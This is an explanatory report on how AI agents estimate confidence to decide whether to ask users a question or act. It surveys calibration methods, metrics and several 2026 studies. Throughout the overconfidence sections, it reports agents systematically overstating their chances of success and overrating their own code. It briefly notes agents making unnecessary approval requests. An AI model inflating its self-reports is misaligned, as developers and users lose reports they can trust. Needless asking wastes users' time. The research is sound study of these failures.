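A long task also requires combining the scores from many steps. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent would act if it used the last score (0.95) or the average (0.825), but ask if it used the minimum (0.50).

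Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how much this choice matters. They ran five models on 478 tasks involving tools, such as changing a flight booking or fixing a phone line. They measured how well each score separated successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging the probability of each turn's action gave an AUROC of 0.73. Using only the first turn gave 0.23, so failures usually scored higher than successes. Of the 240 combinations of model, task set and token-probability score they tried, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

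Commercial interfaces often don't supply the probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to call Claude models through OpenAI's software library, says the setting that requests them is ignored and the field for them is always empty. OpenAI lets developers request them, but its *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the models returned probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and not when the output had to follow a fixed format, which agents that call tools often need. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that the same kind of request worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. These are individual reports about particular models, so developers have to test the model they intend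 to use.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Another method is to run the model several times on the same input and count how often it gives the same answer. If eight runs out of ten pick the Dana in finance, the confidence is 0.8. This needs only the model's output, so it works through any interface that allows some random variation between runs.

The drawback is the price. *No Answer Needed* (2025) puts the usual number of samples at 10 to 20 per question, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some methods multiply the cost of a query by 2 to 20 or more. An agent that took 10 samples at each of 20 steps would make 200 calls for one task. Some interfaces restrict sampling too. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request, and for recent Claude models it rejects any temperature below 1. (Temperature is the setting that controls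 how much samples vary.)

Bouchard and Chauhan sampled whole tasks instead of single steps. They ran each task once at a temperature of 0 and three more times at 0.7, then compared the runs. This is easy with a simulated user and a copy of the database. A live assistant can't repeat real actions, such as sending invitations, just to compare the results, so it would need a safe copy of its environment and a simulated user. Resampling only the next action avoids this problem, but its best AUROC in a smaller test on airline tasks was 0.59.

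Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee success either. The score that did best on average compared which kinds of tool the runs used and ignored the details passed to them, so a run that invites one Dana and a run that invites the other agree perfectly. Another score used a second model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. It fell to 0.34 for a model that completed only 11% of its telecom tasks, where most comparisons were between two failed runs.

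### Probes and trained calibrators

A developer who has past tasks with known outcomes can train a small model to predict success. A probe is a model of this kind that uses the language model's internal activations, the numbers the language model computes while reading and writing. The method in *No Answer Needed* requires only a single pass through the language model and one calculation that takes little compute. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents and estimates success from internal states over the whole run, which a live system already computes as it writes.

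Most commercial models don't expose their internal states. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 confidence methods for medical consultations, and 16 of them needed internal access, so they worked only with open models. A calibrator can also learn from token probabilities over the whole task, as in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), but only if the interface returns them.

The other constraint is a shortage of labelled data. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes agent runs as slow and expensive to collect, which keeps datasets small. An assistant that gets 80 of 100 bookings right has only 20 failures to learn from, and they may have little in common.

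Another option is to fine-tune the model to state more accurate confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models this way and then tested them with repeated samples. On questions unlike those in training, the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy fell from about 31 percentage points to 18. An 18-point error would still put many decisions on the wrong side of a threshold.

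### A number in the model's own words

Of the methods that work almost everywhere, asking the model how likely it is to be right takes the least compute. The model can write a number next to each action, or reread the transcript and judge it in one extra call.

Bouchard and Chauhan found that these self-assessments were the strongest option requiring little compute in most of their settings. One version, which uses the probability the model gives to the word "True", reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 across the five models on one set of tasks, but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Oh and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69 with stated confidence and two token-probability scores on GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. They warn that stated confidence tends to rise as the agent's history gets longer.

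The table compares the methods. The AUROC figures come from Bouchard and Chauhan and overstate every method's performance, because they average the best-performing score for each model and set of tasks, chosen after the results were known.

| Method | What it needs | Extra work per task | Commercial interface | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | None | Only if the provider returns them | 0.63 |
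| Agreement among samples | Repeated runs | Three full runs in this test | Yes, at a multiple of the price | 0.60–0.71 |
| Probe or calibrator | Internal states or token probabilities, plus labelled tasks | Very little after training | Rarely | Not tested |
| Self-assessment | A prompt | One call | Yes, for a stated number | 0.69 |

Bouchard and Chauhan computed all of these scores after the agent had taken its last action. An ask-or-act rule needs a score earlier, when a question can still prevent a mistake. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test whether acting on the scores during a task improves the result.

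OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 uses written instructions instead of a confidence number. It advises developers to list the actions that need confirmation, such as purchases, and to tell the model when to ask about an important ambiguity. It also warns that repeating instructions like "ask first" can produce unnecessary approval requests. Such instructions still imply a confidence threshold, but nobody can check it against the user's costs.

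### Asking the model for two numbers

Matsnev's study uses only prompting, arguing that most deployed agents have no token probabilities, no labelled tasks and no time for repeated runs. Its main change is to have the agent state two numbers at each step. The first, request uncertainty, is how much the user has left open. The second, action confidence, is how likely the chosen action is to move the task forward.

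The agent writes its reasoning first, then the request uncertainty, the action and the action confidence, with a short explanation of each number. The prompt defines three points on the scale for request uncertainty:

- 0: the request has exactly one correct interpretation.
- 0.5: the user probably has a preference they haven't stated.
- 1: critical details are missing.

If the number reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, the prompt requires the agent to ask for clarification. The numbers and explanations stay in the agent's history, so it can use them in later steps.

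Matsnev compared this with two prompts that elicit a single confidence value. The one from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps the agent's earlier values in the history, while the other doesn't show them to the agent. With either prompt, agents could also ask questions and were instructed to do so if the goal was ambiguous.

The five models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran 100 tasks per prompt on each of two benchmarks, and Matsnev removed information from half the tasks. In WebShop-Clarification, a simulated online shop, the incomplete requests left out details such as colour or material. In ALFWorld-Clarification, a text-based household simulation, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full version and continued.

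The score is F1, which combines precision (the proportion of tasks the agent asked about that were incomplete) and recall (the proportion of incomplete tasks that it asked about). The scores are averages over the five models, with a policy of always asking added for comparison.

| Prompt | F1, ALFWorld-Clarification | F1, WebShop-Clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Single confidence, kept in memory | 0.50 | 0.21 |
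| Two numbers | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On ALFWorld-Clarification, the two-number prompt improved F1 by 73% over the single confidence and by 36% over the version with memory. Yet an agent that asked about every task would have scored almost the same there, and much better on WebShop-Clarification, because F1 gives no credit for correctly deciding not to ask. The two-number prompt made the right choice on 68% of tasks on ALFWorld-Clarification and 49% on WebShop-Clarification, where always asking would score 50%. So the method could tell clear household requests from vague ones to some extent, but it did no better than chance on shopping requests.

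F1 also doesn't account for the time that mistakes and questions take. On ALFWorld-Clarification, GPT-5.1 rarely asked needlessly but missed about half the incomplete requests. DeepSeek caught 93% of them but also asked about nearly two-thirds of the complete ones. Suppose half of all guesses on incomplete requests are wrong, each wrong guess wastes 20 minutes, and each question takes 1 minute. Over 100 tasks, the excess loss is then about 234 minutes for GPT-5.1 and 64 for DeepSeek. If each question takes 5 minutes instead, DeepSeek does worse, with an excess loss of about 178 minutes compared with 137 for GPT-5.1.

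The second number may not have caused the improvement. The two-number prompt also includes instructions to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, while the other prompts have only one general sentence about ambiguity. Matsnev didn't test a single-confidence prompt with the same instructions, so the results don't separate the two effects.

Better asking didn't lead to more completed tasks, either. Average success on ALFWorld-Clarification was 41% with the single confidence number and 37% with two, although asking carried no penalty and the answers were complete. On WebShop-Clarification it was about 10% with either prompt. Matsnev thinks the extra instructions use up reasoning that the task needs, and reports that average success over all five benchmarks in the study fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. With at most 2,500 runs per prompt, a drop that small could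 be due to chance.

Matsnev also compared thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Average F1 was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.50 respectively on ALFWorld-Clarification, and 0.46, 0.46 and 0.29 on WebShop-Clarification. The scale probably explains most of this pattern. If a model uses only the three defined points, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 lead to the same choices, but at 0.75 the agent stops asking about requests it rated 0.5. GPT-5.1 nearly stopped asking on ALFWorld-Clarification at 0.75 and caught only 4% of the incomplete requests. DeepSeek, which had been asking too often, improved from 0.72 to 0.88.

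None of these thresholds is calculated from the costs, and none can replace 1 − c/L, because a request uncertainty of 0.5 doesn't mean that a guess will be wrong half the time. To use request uncertainty in the ask-or-act rule, a developer would have to measure how often guesses fail at each level of uncertainty and how much an answer helps.

The action confidence has a similar problem. It stayed above the observed success rate for every model, prompt and benchmark. With GPT-5.1, the average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. Part of that gap may arise because the model rated its confidence in an action, while Matsnev compared the rating from the last step with the success of the whole task. Clicking "buy" can be the right action on the current page even if the wrong shirt is in the basket. Matsnev concludes that the numbers can help rank likely successes above likely failures, but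 need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

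## Testing and correcting the confidence number

A developer can test a confidence score on past tasks if the agent recorded its confidence each time and someone checked whether the action was right. Suppose the meeting assistant has made ten bookings without asking, so every guess has a known outcome, and it reported only three different confidence values.

| Confidence | Bookings | Right | Observed success | Gap |
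|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

### Five tests on ten bookings

A reliability diagram plots observed success against stated confidence. The points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. All three points here lie below it, so the assistant is overconfident at every level. If scores take many values, the developer first groups them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.

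The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and observed success, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. Here it is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 0.18. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that ECE depends on how the developer draws the bins and tends to be too high when bins hold few tasks.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right booking as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A right booking at 0.98 contributes 0.0004 and a wrong one contributes 0.96. The average over the ten bookings is 0.23. Reporting the overall success rate, 0.70, for every booking would give 0.21, so by this measure the assistant's confidence numbers are worse than a constant. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a bad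 value doesn't show which of them is poor.

AUROC measures only discrimination. Pairing each of the 7 right bookings with each of the 3 wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right booking has the higher score in 10 pairs, and the two scores are tied in 7. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (10 + 3.5)/21, or 0.64.

The most important test for an ask-or-act rule is the excess loss at the threshold in use. If an error loses the user 20 minutes and a question takes 1 minute, the threshold is 0.95, so the assistant acts on the five bookings with a confidence of 0.98. If their true success rate is the observed 0.80, acting loses 4 minutes per booking on average, while asking takes 1. The excess loss is therefore 3 minutes per booking, or 15 minutes in total. The assistant correctly asks about the other five.

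If an error wasted only 5 minutes, the threshold would be 0.80 and the assistant would act on eight bookings. The excess loss would then be 2 minutes in total, but the ECE, Brier score and AUROC would be the same, because none of them takes the user's costs into account.

The example also shows how much a developer could gain by correcting the scores. At the 0.95 threshold, the assistant loses 25 minutes, 20 on one mistake and 5 on questions. If it used the observed success rates as its confidence, it would ask 10 questions and lose 10 minutes. With a score that perfectly separated right from wrong bookings, it would ask only 3 questions and lose 3 minutes. Recalibration can save 15 minutes, but saving the other 7 requires better discrimination.

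Ten bookings are far too few to test the assistant's confidence number. Even if its 0.98 were accurate, five bookings would include at least one mistake about 10% of the time. To show that a group of actions succeeds more than 95% of the time, a developer needs about 59 successes in a row, because at a true success rate of 95% such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. For a threshold of 99.5%, the developer needs 598.

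### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran most of these tests on coding agents. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems with automatic tests. A typical fix changes 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote patches for the tasks. A second agent running the same model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the probability that the patch would pass.

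The second agent saw only the task and the existing code before the work, and also saw the patch afterward. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Brackets show 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
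| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every average estimate is far above the actual success rate. Individual estimates also erred toward overconfidence. On tasks that failed, 62% of estimates were 70% or higher, while on tasks that passed, only 11% were below 30%. Agreement between models didn't help much either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

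The AUROCs are low, and most of the intervals include 0.5, which is chance level. For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the one made after it, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task in the qutebrowser web browser, the agent first gave 45% because it lacked the exact name of a setting. It raised this to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

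A model's bias towards its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for confidence estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Confidence fell as the work went on, with Claude's average going from 58% to 37% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%. It fell on successful runs as well as failed ones. The averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence dropped slightly further on the successes. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore interrupt good and bad runs about equally. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose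 from 0.49 to 0.64.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For one patch that failed, a one-line fix for a library catalogue, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%.

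Lowering an overconfident agent's estimates improves its calibration, even if they drop equally for good and bad patches. This happened with GPT, whose estimates dropped by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed. Estimates dropped more on failures than on passes for Claude (16 points against 8) and Gemini (18 against 5), so the instruction may have helped them tell good patches from bad ones. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance for either model.

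### What recalibration can't add

If a lower score is all that GPT needs, a developer can lower it without a second review. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed outcomes, to GPT's ordinary after-the-work estimates. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, much lower than the 0.30 from looking for bugs. (On 100 fresh tasks, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically show a gap of about 0.04 by chance, so 0.01 is probably flattering.)

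The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because Platt scaling changes the scores but not their order, and AUROC depends only on the order. The scaled scores therefore give little information about a particular patch beyond the overall pass rate of about 35%.

Suppose the raw confidence scores of successful and failed patches follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the AUROC is 0.58. With a success rate of 35% and perfect recalibration, nine scores in ten then lie between about 25% and 46%. None comes near 95%, so a rule that accepts a patch only at 95% confidence or higher always asks a developer to review the patch and, if necessary, correct it. If that took 1 minute and accepting a bad patch lost 20, accepting every patch would lose an average of 13 minutes per task, compared with 1 minute for always asking.

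Recalibration is still worth doing. Gemini's raw confidence estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so the same rule would have accepted most of its patches, although 78% of them failed. Recalibration would prevent those silent errors, but the agent would then ask about everything.

With the same discrimination but a success rate of 98%, most recalibrated scores lie between 97% and 99%, so the agent almost always acts. In both cases, the success rate for that type of task determines the choice, and the individual score rarely changes it.

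The next table uses the same two-curve model to show how much discrimination an assistant needs. The assistant makes 100 bookings, gets 80% right without asking and has perfectly calibrated scores. A question takes 1 minute, so always asking takes 100 minutes. The figures are the total minutes lost to mistakes and questions.

| AUROC | Loss when an error costs 20 minutes (threshold 0.95) | Loss when an error costs 5 minutes (threshold 0.80) |
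|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.70 | 99 | 77 |
| 0.85 | 84 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 40 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 20 |

At a threshold of 0.95, a score with an AUROC of 0.70 saves only a minute. At a threshold of 0.80, even a score with an AUROC of 0.58 saves 9 minutes, because scores close to the success rate fall on both sides of the threshold. A weak score can therefore help when the threshold is near the usual success rate, but it is nearly useless when the two are far apart.

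This also affects how a developer should choose between scores. Taking the higher of GPT's estimates before and after the work gave the best AUROC in its tests, 0.68, but an ECE of 0.44. A developer with enough labelled tasks can correct the ECE afterwards, so AUROC is the better guide to which score to recalibrate. (With only 100 tasks, the 0.68 could itself be partly luck.)

### Scores from the whole run

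Better discrimination requires more information about each task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, from Salesforce, gets this information from the token probabilities of an agent's entire run. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, turns them into 48 features, including how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, confidence at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression combines the features into a probability of success. One version drops most of the features, which reduces the risk of fitting noise when there are only a few hundred labelled runs.

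The table compares this smaller version with the agent's stated confidence on three sets of questions. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields.

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
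| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the AUROC rises by about 0.1, which recalibrating the stated confidence could not have done. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE falls to nearly zero but the AUROC hardly changes, much as with GPT's patches. The most useful features come mainly from the first and last steps on GPQA, but are spread across the run on SimpleQA.

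An AUROC of about 0.75 would help an assistant whose mistakes do little harm, but not one that needs 0.95 confidence to act. A language model graded most of the answers, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so its labels aren't accurate enough to show whether an agent's success rate is above or below 95%.

Like the scores Bouchard and Chauhan tested, this score is available only after the run has finished, when it is too late to prevent mistakes by asking the user a question.

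### Whether a warning comes in time

Lin and colleagues propose a protocol for testing an agent's confidence while it works. At every step, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed, and the tester compares this with the final outcome. The tester reports the gap separately for early and late steps and keeps its sign, because underconfidence at the start and overconfidence at the end can cancel out in an average. The stated confidence also has to beat a simple baseline that uses only the number of steps taken. The tester computes confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, since all steps in a run share one outcome.

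Multiplying the confidence of individual steps can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, so it is better to ask about the whole task directly. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is right for each step, and the product is 25%, but both steps succeed together 50% of the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but they never both succeed. Steps in real tasks also depend on each other. For example, an assistant that picks the wrong Dana will also check the wrong calendar.

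Lin and colleagues tried the protocol on HotpotQA and ALFWorld. In HotpotQA, an agent has at most six steps to look up several articles and answer a question. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, it has up to 50 steps. The gaps below are stated confidence minus observed success, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
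| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four combinations were heavily overconfident at late steps, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 estimates. This is probably because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit are likely to fail, and the stated confidence doesn't fall enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than the older Qwen model but was worse calibrated, with an overall ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.13.

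On ALFWorld, the step count alone was a better predictor than stated confidence. Its AUROC was about 0.76 for both models, while that of stated confidence was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29, well below chance, for Llama. On HotpotQA, most runs take about three steps, so the step count is a weak predictor, and Gemini's confidence ranked runs better.

Recalibration could not correct these faults. For Qwen on HotpotQA, a single correction for all steps cut the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. For Llama, the correction moved nearly every estimate to 11%, the average success rate across steps. The ECE fell below 0.001, which is close to perfect calibration, but the AUROC was 0.50, meaning the score gave no information about which runs would fail.

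More labelled runs didn't improve the ranking either. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of trials, and 200 almost always did. But the recalibrated score's AUROC never rose above the original's.

Lin and colleagues used an exact planner built into ALFWorld to find the first step that took the agent further from its goal. In runs with such a mistake, this step came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Average confidence in the mistaken action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. Llama's confidence also averaged roughly 0.84 across all its actions in the run, so the mistake didn't stand out by its confidence score.

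In about 60% of these runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because recovering used too many steps. A warning that appears only once the run looks bad therefore comes too late, and the agent has to ask before its first mistake, while its confidence is still high.

Training can make early estimates more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating confidence that matched the outcome of the whole task. On ALFWorld, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. The trained agent's confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less useful for predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

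Recognising a difficult task at the start is more useful for an ask-or-act rule, because the agent can ask before it does any damage. However, the test covered only small models, and a confidence estimate can score well just by reflecting the length of the run. On recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained confidence estimate in two of three environments.

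### Why a calibrator fails on other tasks and models

A calibrator converts raw scores to probabilities using results from one model on one mix of tasks. Suppose a developer fits it on bookings of which 80% are right, and the assistant then moves to a department with more duplicate names, where only 50% are right. The overall odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. If right and wrong bookings still produce the same kinds of raw scores as before, the odds at every score also fall by a factor of four. A booking that the calibrator puts at 0.95, or 19:1, now has odds of 4.75:1, or a probability of 0.83. The assistant still acts on the 0.95 estimate, with an excess loss of about 2.5 minutes each time. A developer who knew the new success rate could correct the estimates by dividing the odds by four.

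In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained directly on that exam. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.645 and 0.644. The paper attributes the poor calibration to differences between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. A lower success rate on the harder exam would also explain why calibration got worse without affecting the ranking.

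Transfer worked better between similar tasks. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself. Salesforce also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a collection of assistant tasks that need planning and tools. The general calibrator's ECE was better than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA directly (0.118 compared with 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 compared with 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

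A single model's overconfidence can change with the difficulty of the questions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own ability with their accuracy on standard and hard questions. The GPT model tested gave ratings that were almost exactly right on the standard questions but 43 percentage points too high on the hard ones. Claude's ratings were 8 points too low on the standard questions and 17 points too high on the hard ones. A correction fitted on the standard questions would have barely changed GPT's ratings and would have raised Claude's, making Claude's worse on the hard questions.

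A model that overestimates its work can be followed by a version that underestimates it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked coding agents to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests gave the real scores. Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its work by 20 points on average, while its successor, Opus 5, usually underrated its own by more than 10. A developer who subtracted 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates and kept that correction after upgrading would have made Opus 5's estimates about 30 points too low. The wording and timing of the request for a score also differed between the two models' experiments, which may account for some of the change.

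### What current scores are good enough for

There is less evidence on the successors to the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, sometimes scoring it in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50. Opus 5 underrated its work on most programs, which is the safer error. But on the source code of the PHP programming language, both models rated their work at around 70 when the real scores were 7 and 14.5. These experiments were preliminary, and they asked the models to rate the quality of their work instead of the probability of success. They also left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the newest models in the wider study.

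*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could judge which command-line tasks it could complete. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on 46 independent tasks fell from 0.19 to 0.14 when the software that runs the model as an agent was changed, but the drop could have been due to chance.

Models do better when they rate a single answer. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of questions right, with an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.10. Stating 76% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.18, so its confidence was higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.09 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.25 when Lin and colleagues had it estimate its success at each step of a search. The questions differed, but the contrast suggests that good calibration on single answers isn't evidence of good calibration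 on whole tasks.

Current confidence scores are useful when mistakes do little harm and the threshold is close to the usual success rate. An assistant that gets 80% of its bookings right and loses 5 minutes on each mistake could use a score with an AUROC of 0.70 to save about a quarter of the time spent on questions, as long as the developer recalibrates the score on that assistant's bookings. A coding agent could also use its estimates to decide which patches a developer should review first, since that requires only a ranking.

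These confidence scores aren't good enough to decide whether an agent may act without asking when the threshold is 0.95 or higher. The AUROCs for whole tasks in these studies are mostly between 0.5 and 0.75. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, a well-calibrated score with an AUROC in that range will almost never reach the threshold. An agent that reports 0.97 in this situation is more likely to be overconfident than to have found an easy task. For actions with thresholds this high, it is better to use the record of how often that type of action succeeds. At a threshold of 0.995, the developer would need about 600 successes without a failure before relying on that record.

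## Estimating what a question costs the user

So far, each question has taken 1 minute of the user's time, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer has to estimate the real figure. Users lose much of this time after they reply, when they are trying to get back to other work and the agent may no longer be able to observe them.

### What makes up the cost

A user who gets a question reads it, decides on an answer, gives it and returns to what they were doing. Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you mean the Dana in finance or the Dana in legal?", and reading, deciding and answering take 5 seconds each. The total time still varies because the time needed to return to a task depends on what the question interrupted. The times below are made up.

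| What the user was doing | Reading, deciding and answering | Returning | Question cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the assistant to finish | 15 seconds | None | 0.25 minutes |
| Sorting email | 15 seconds | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Writing a difficult report | 15 seconds | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 4 minutes |

The question and the reply are the same in all three rows, but the last row costs 16 times as much as the first.

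The question's wording affects the first three parts. A vague question like "Please clarify the attendee" takes longer to answer because the user has to work out what the assistant doesn't understand. If they handed over the task an hour ago, they also have to remember what it was.

Agents often put several questions in one message. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) estimated that customer-service agents asked 5.4 separate questions per session in 2.8 messages. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions and found that the most common was asking several at once.

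Bundling questions can save the user time, though. If two questions take 15 seconds each to answer, the person sorting email loses 2 minutes when they arrive separately but 1.25 minutes when they arrive together, because the user only has to return to work once. The person writing the report loses 4.25 minutes instead of 8. But bundling only works if the agent knows both questions at the same time and the user can answer both.

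Pu and colleagues also count the trust a user loses in an agent that asks too many questions. That loss continues after the user gets back to work and is hard to express in minutes. They also include the wait for a reply, which the question cost here leaves out.

### What interruption research measured

In a laboratory study, *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people partway through a planned series of moves in a puzzle and gave them simple verbal problems to solve. People performed worse when they returned to the puzzle than when they carried out the plan without a break. The researchers were investigating whether a short time to prepare before switching would reduce this effect.

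Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, tried to estimate the cost for a particular person at a particular moment. They expressed it as the number of dollars the person would pay to avoid the interruption, and report that users were comfortable giving such figures. The software can't be sure what the user is doing, so it averages over the possible states:

expected cost of an interruption = the sum over all states of (probability of the state × cost of the interruption in that state)

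Suppose a user would pay $2.00 to avoid a question when they are hard to interrupt, $0.50 when moderately busy and $0.10 when free. If the assistant assigns these states probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected cost of a question is $0.60. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it is $1.68. If the user values a minute at $0.50, these amounts are equivalent to 1.2 minutes and about 3.4 minutes. If acting without asking has an expected loss of 2 minutes, the assistant should ask in the first case and act in the second.

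To learn the probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible recorded office workers' computer activity, calendars and surroundings, and filmed the workers over their shoulders. The workers then watched the video and marked when the cost of interrupting them was low, medium or high. From these labels, the software learned to predict the cost from the recorded activity. It also predicted how long it would be until the cost was low and stayed low for at least five minutes. An agent could use this second prediction to delay a question that isn't urgent.

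One worker's data covered about five hours, divided into 9,384 two-second periods. The worker's labels changed 202 times, or about once every minute and a half. An estimate that is right when the agent starts a task may therefore be wrong by the time the agent has a question.

Horvitz and Apacible trained this worker's model on a random 85% of the periods and tested it on the rest, so most test periods were only seconds from a training period. This makes the test much easier than predicting the cost on another day.

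The cost of a question also depends on how it reaches the user. In an example from an earlier alert system, a phone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent pop-up the lowest. A designer can therefore lower the cost by choosing a quieter way to ask, although the user may then take longer to notice.

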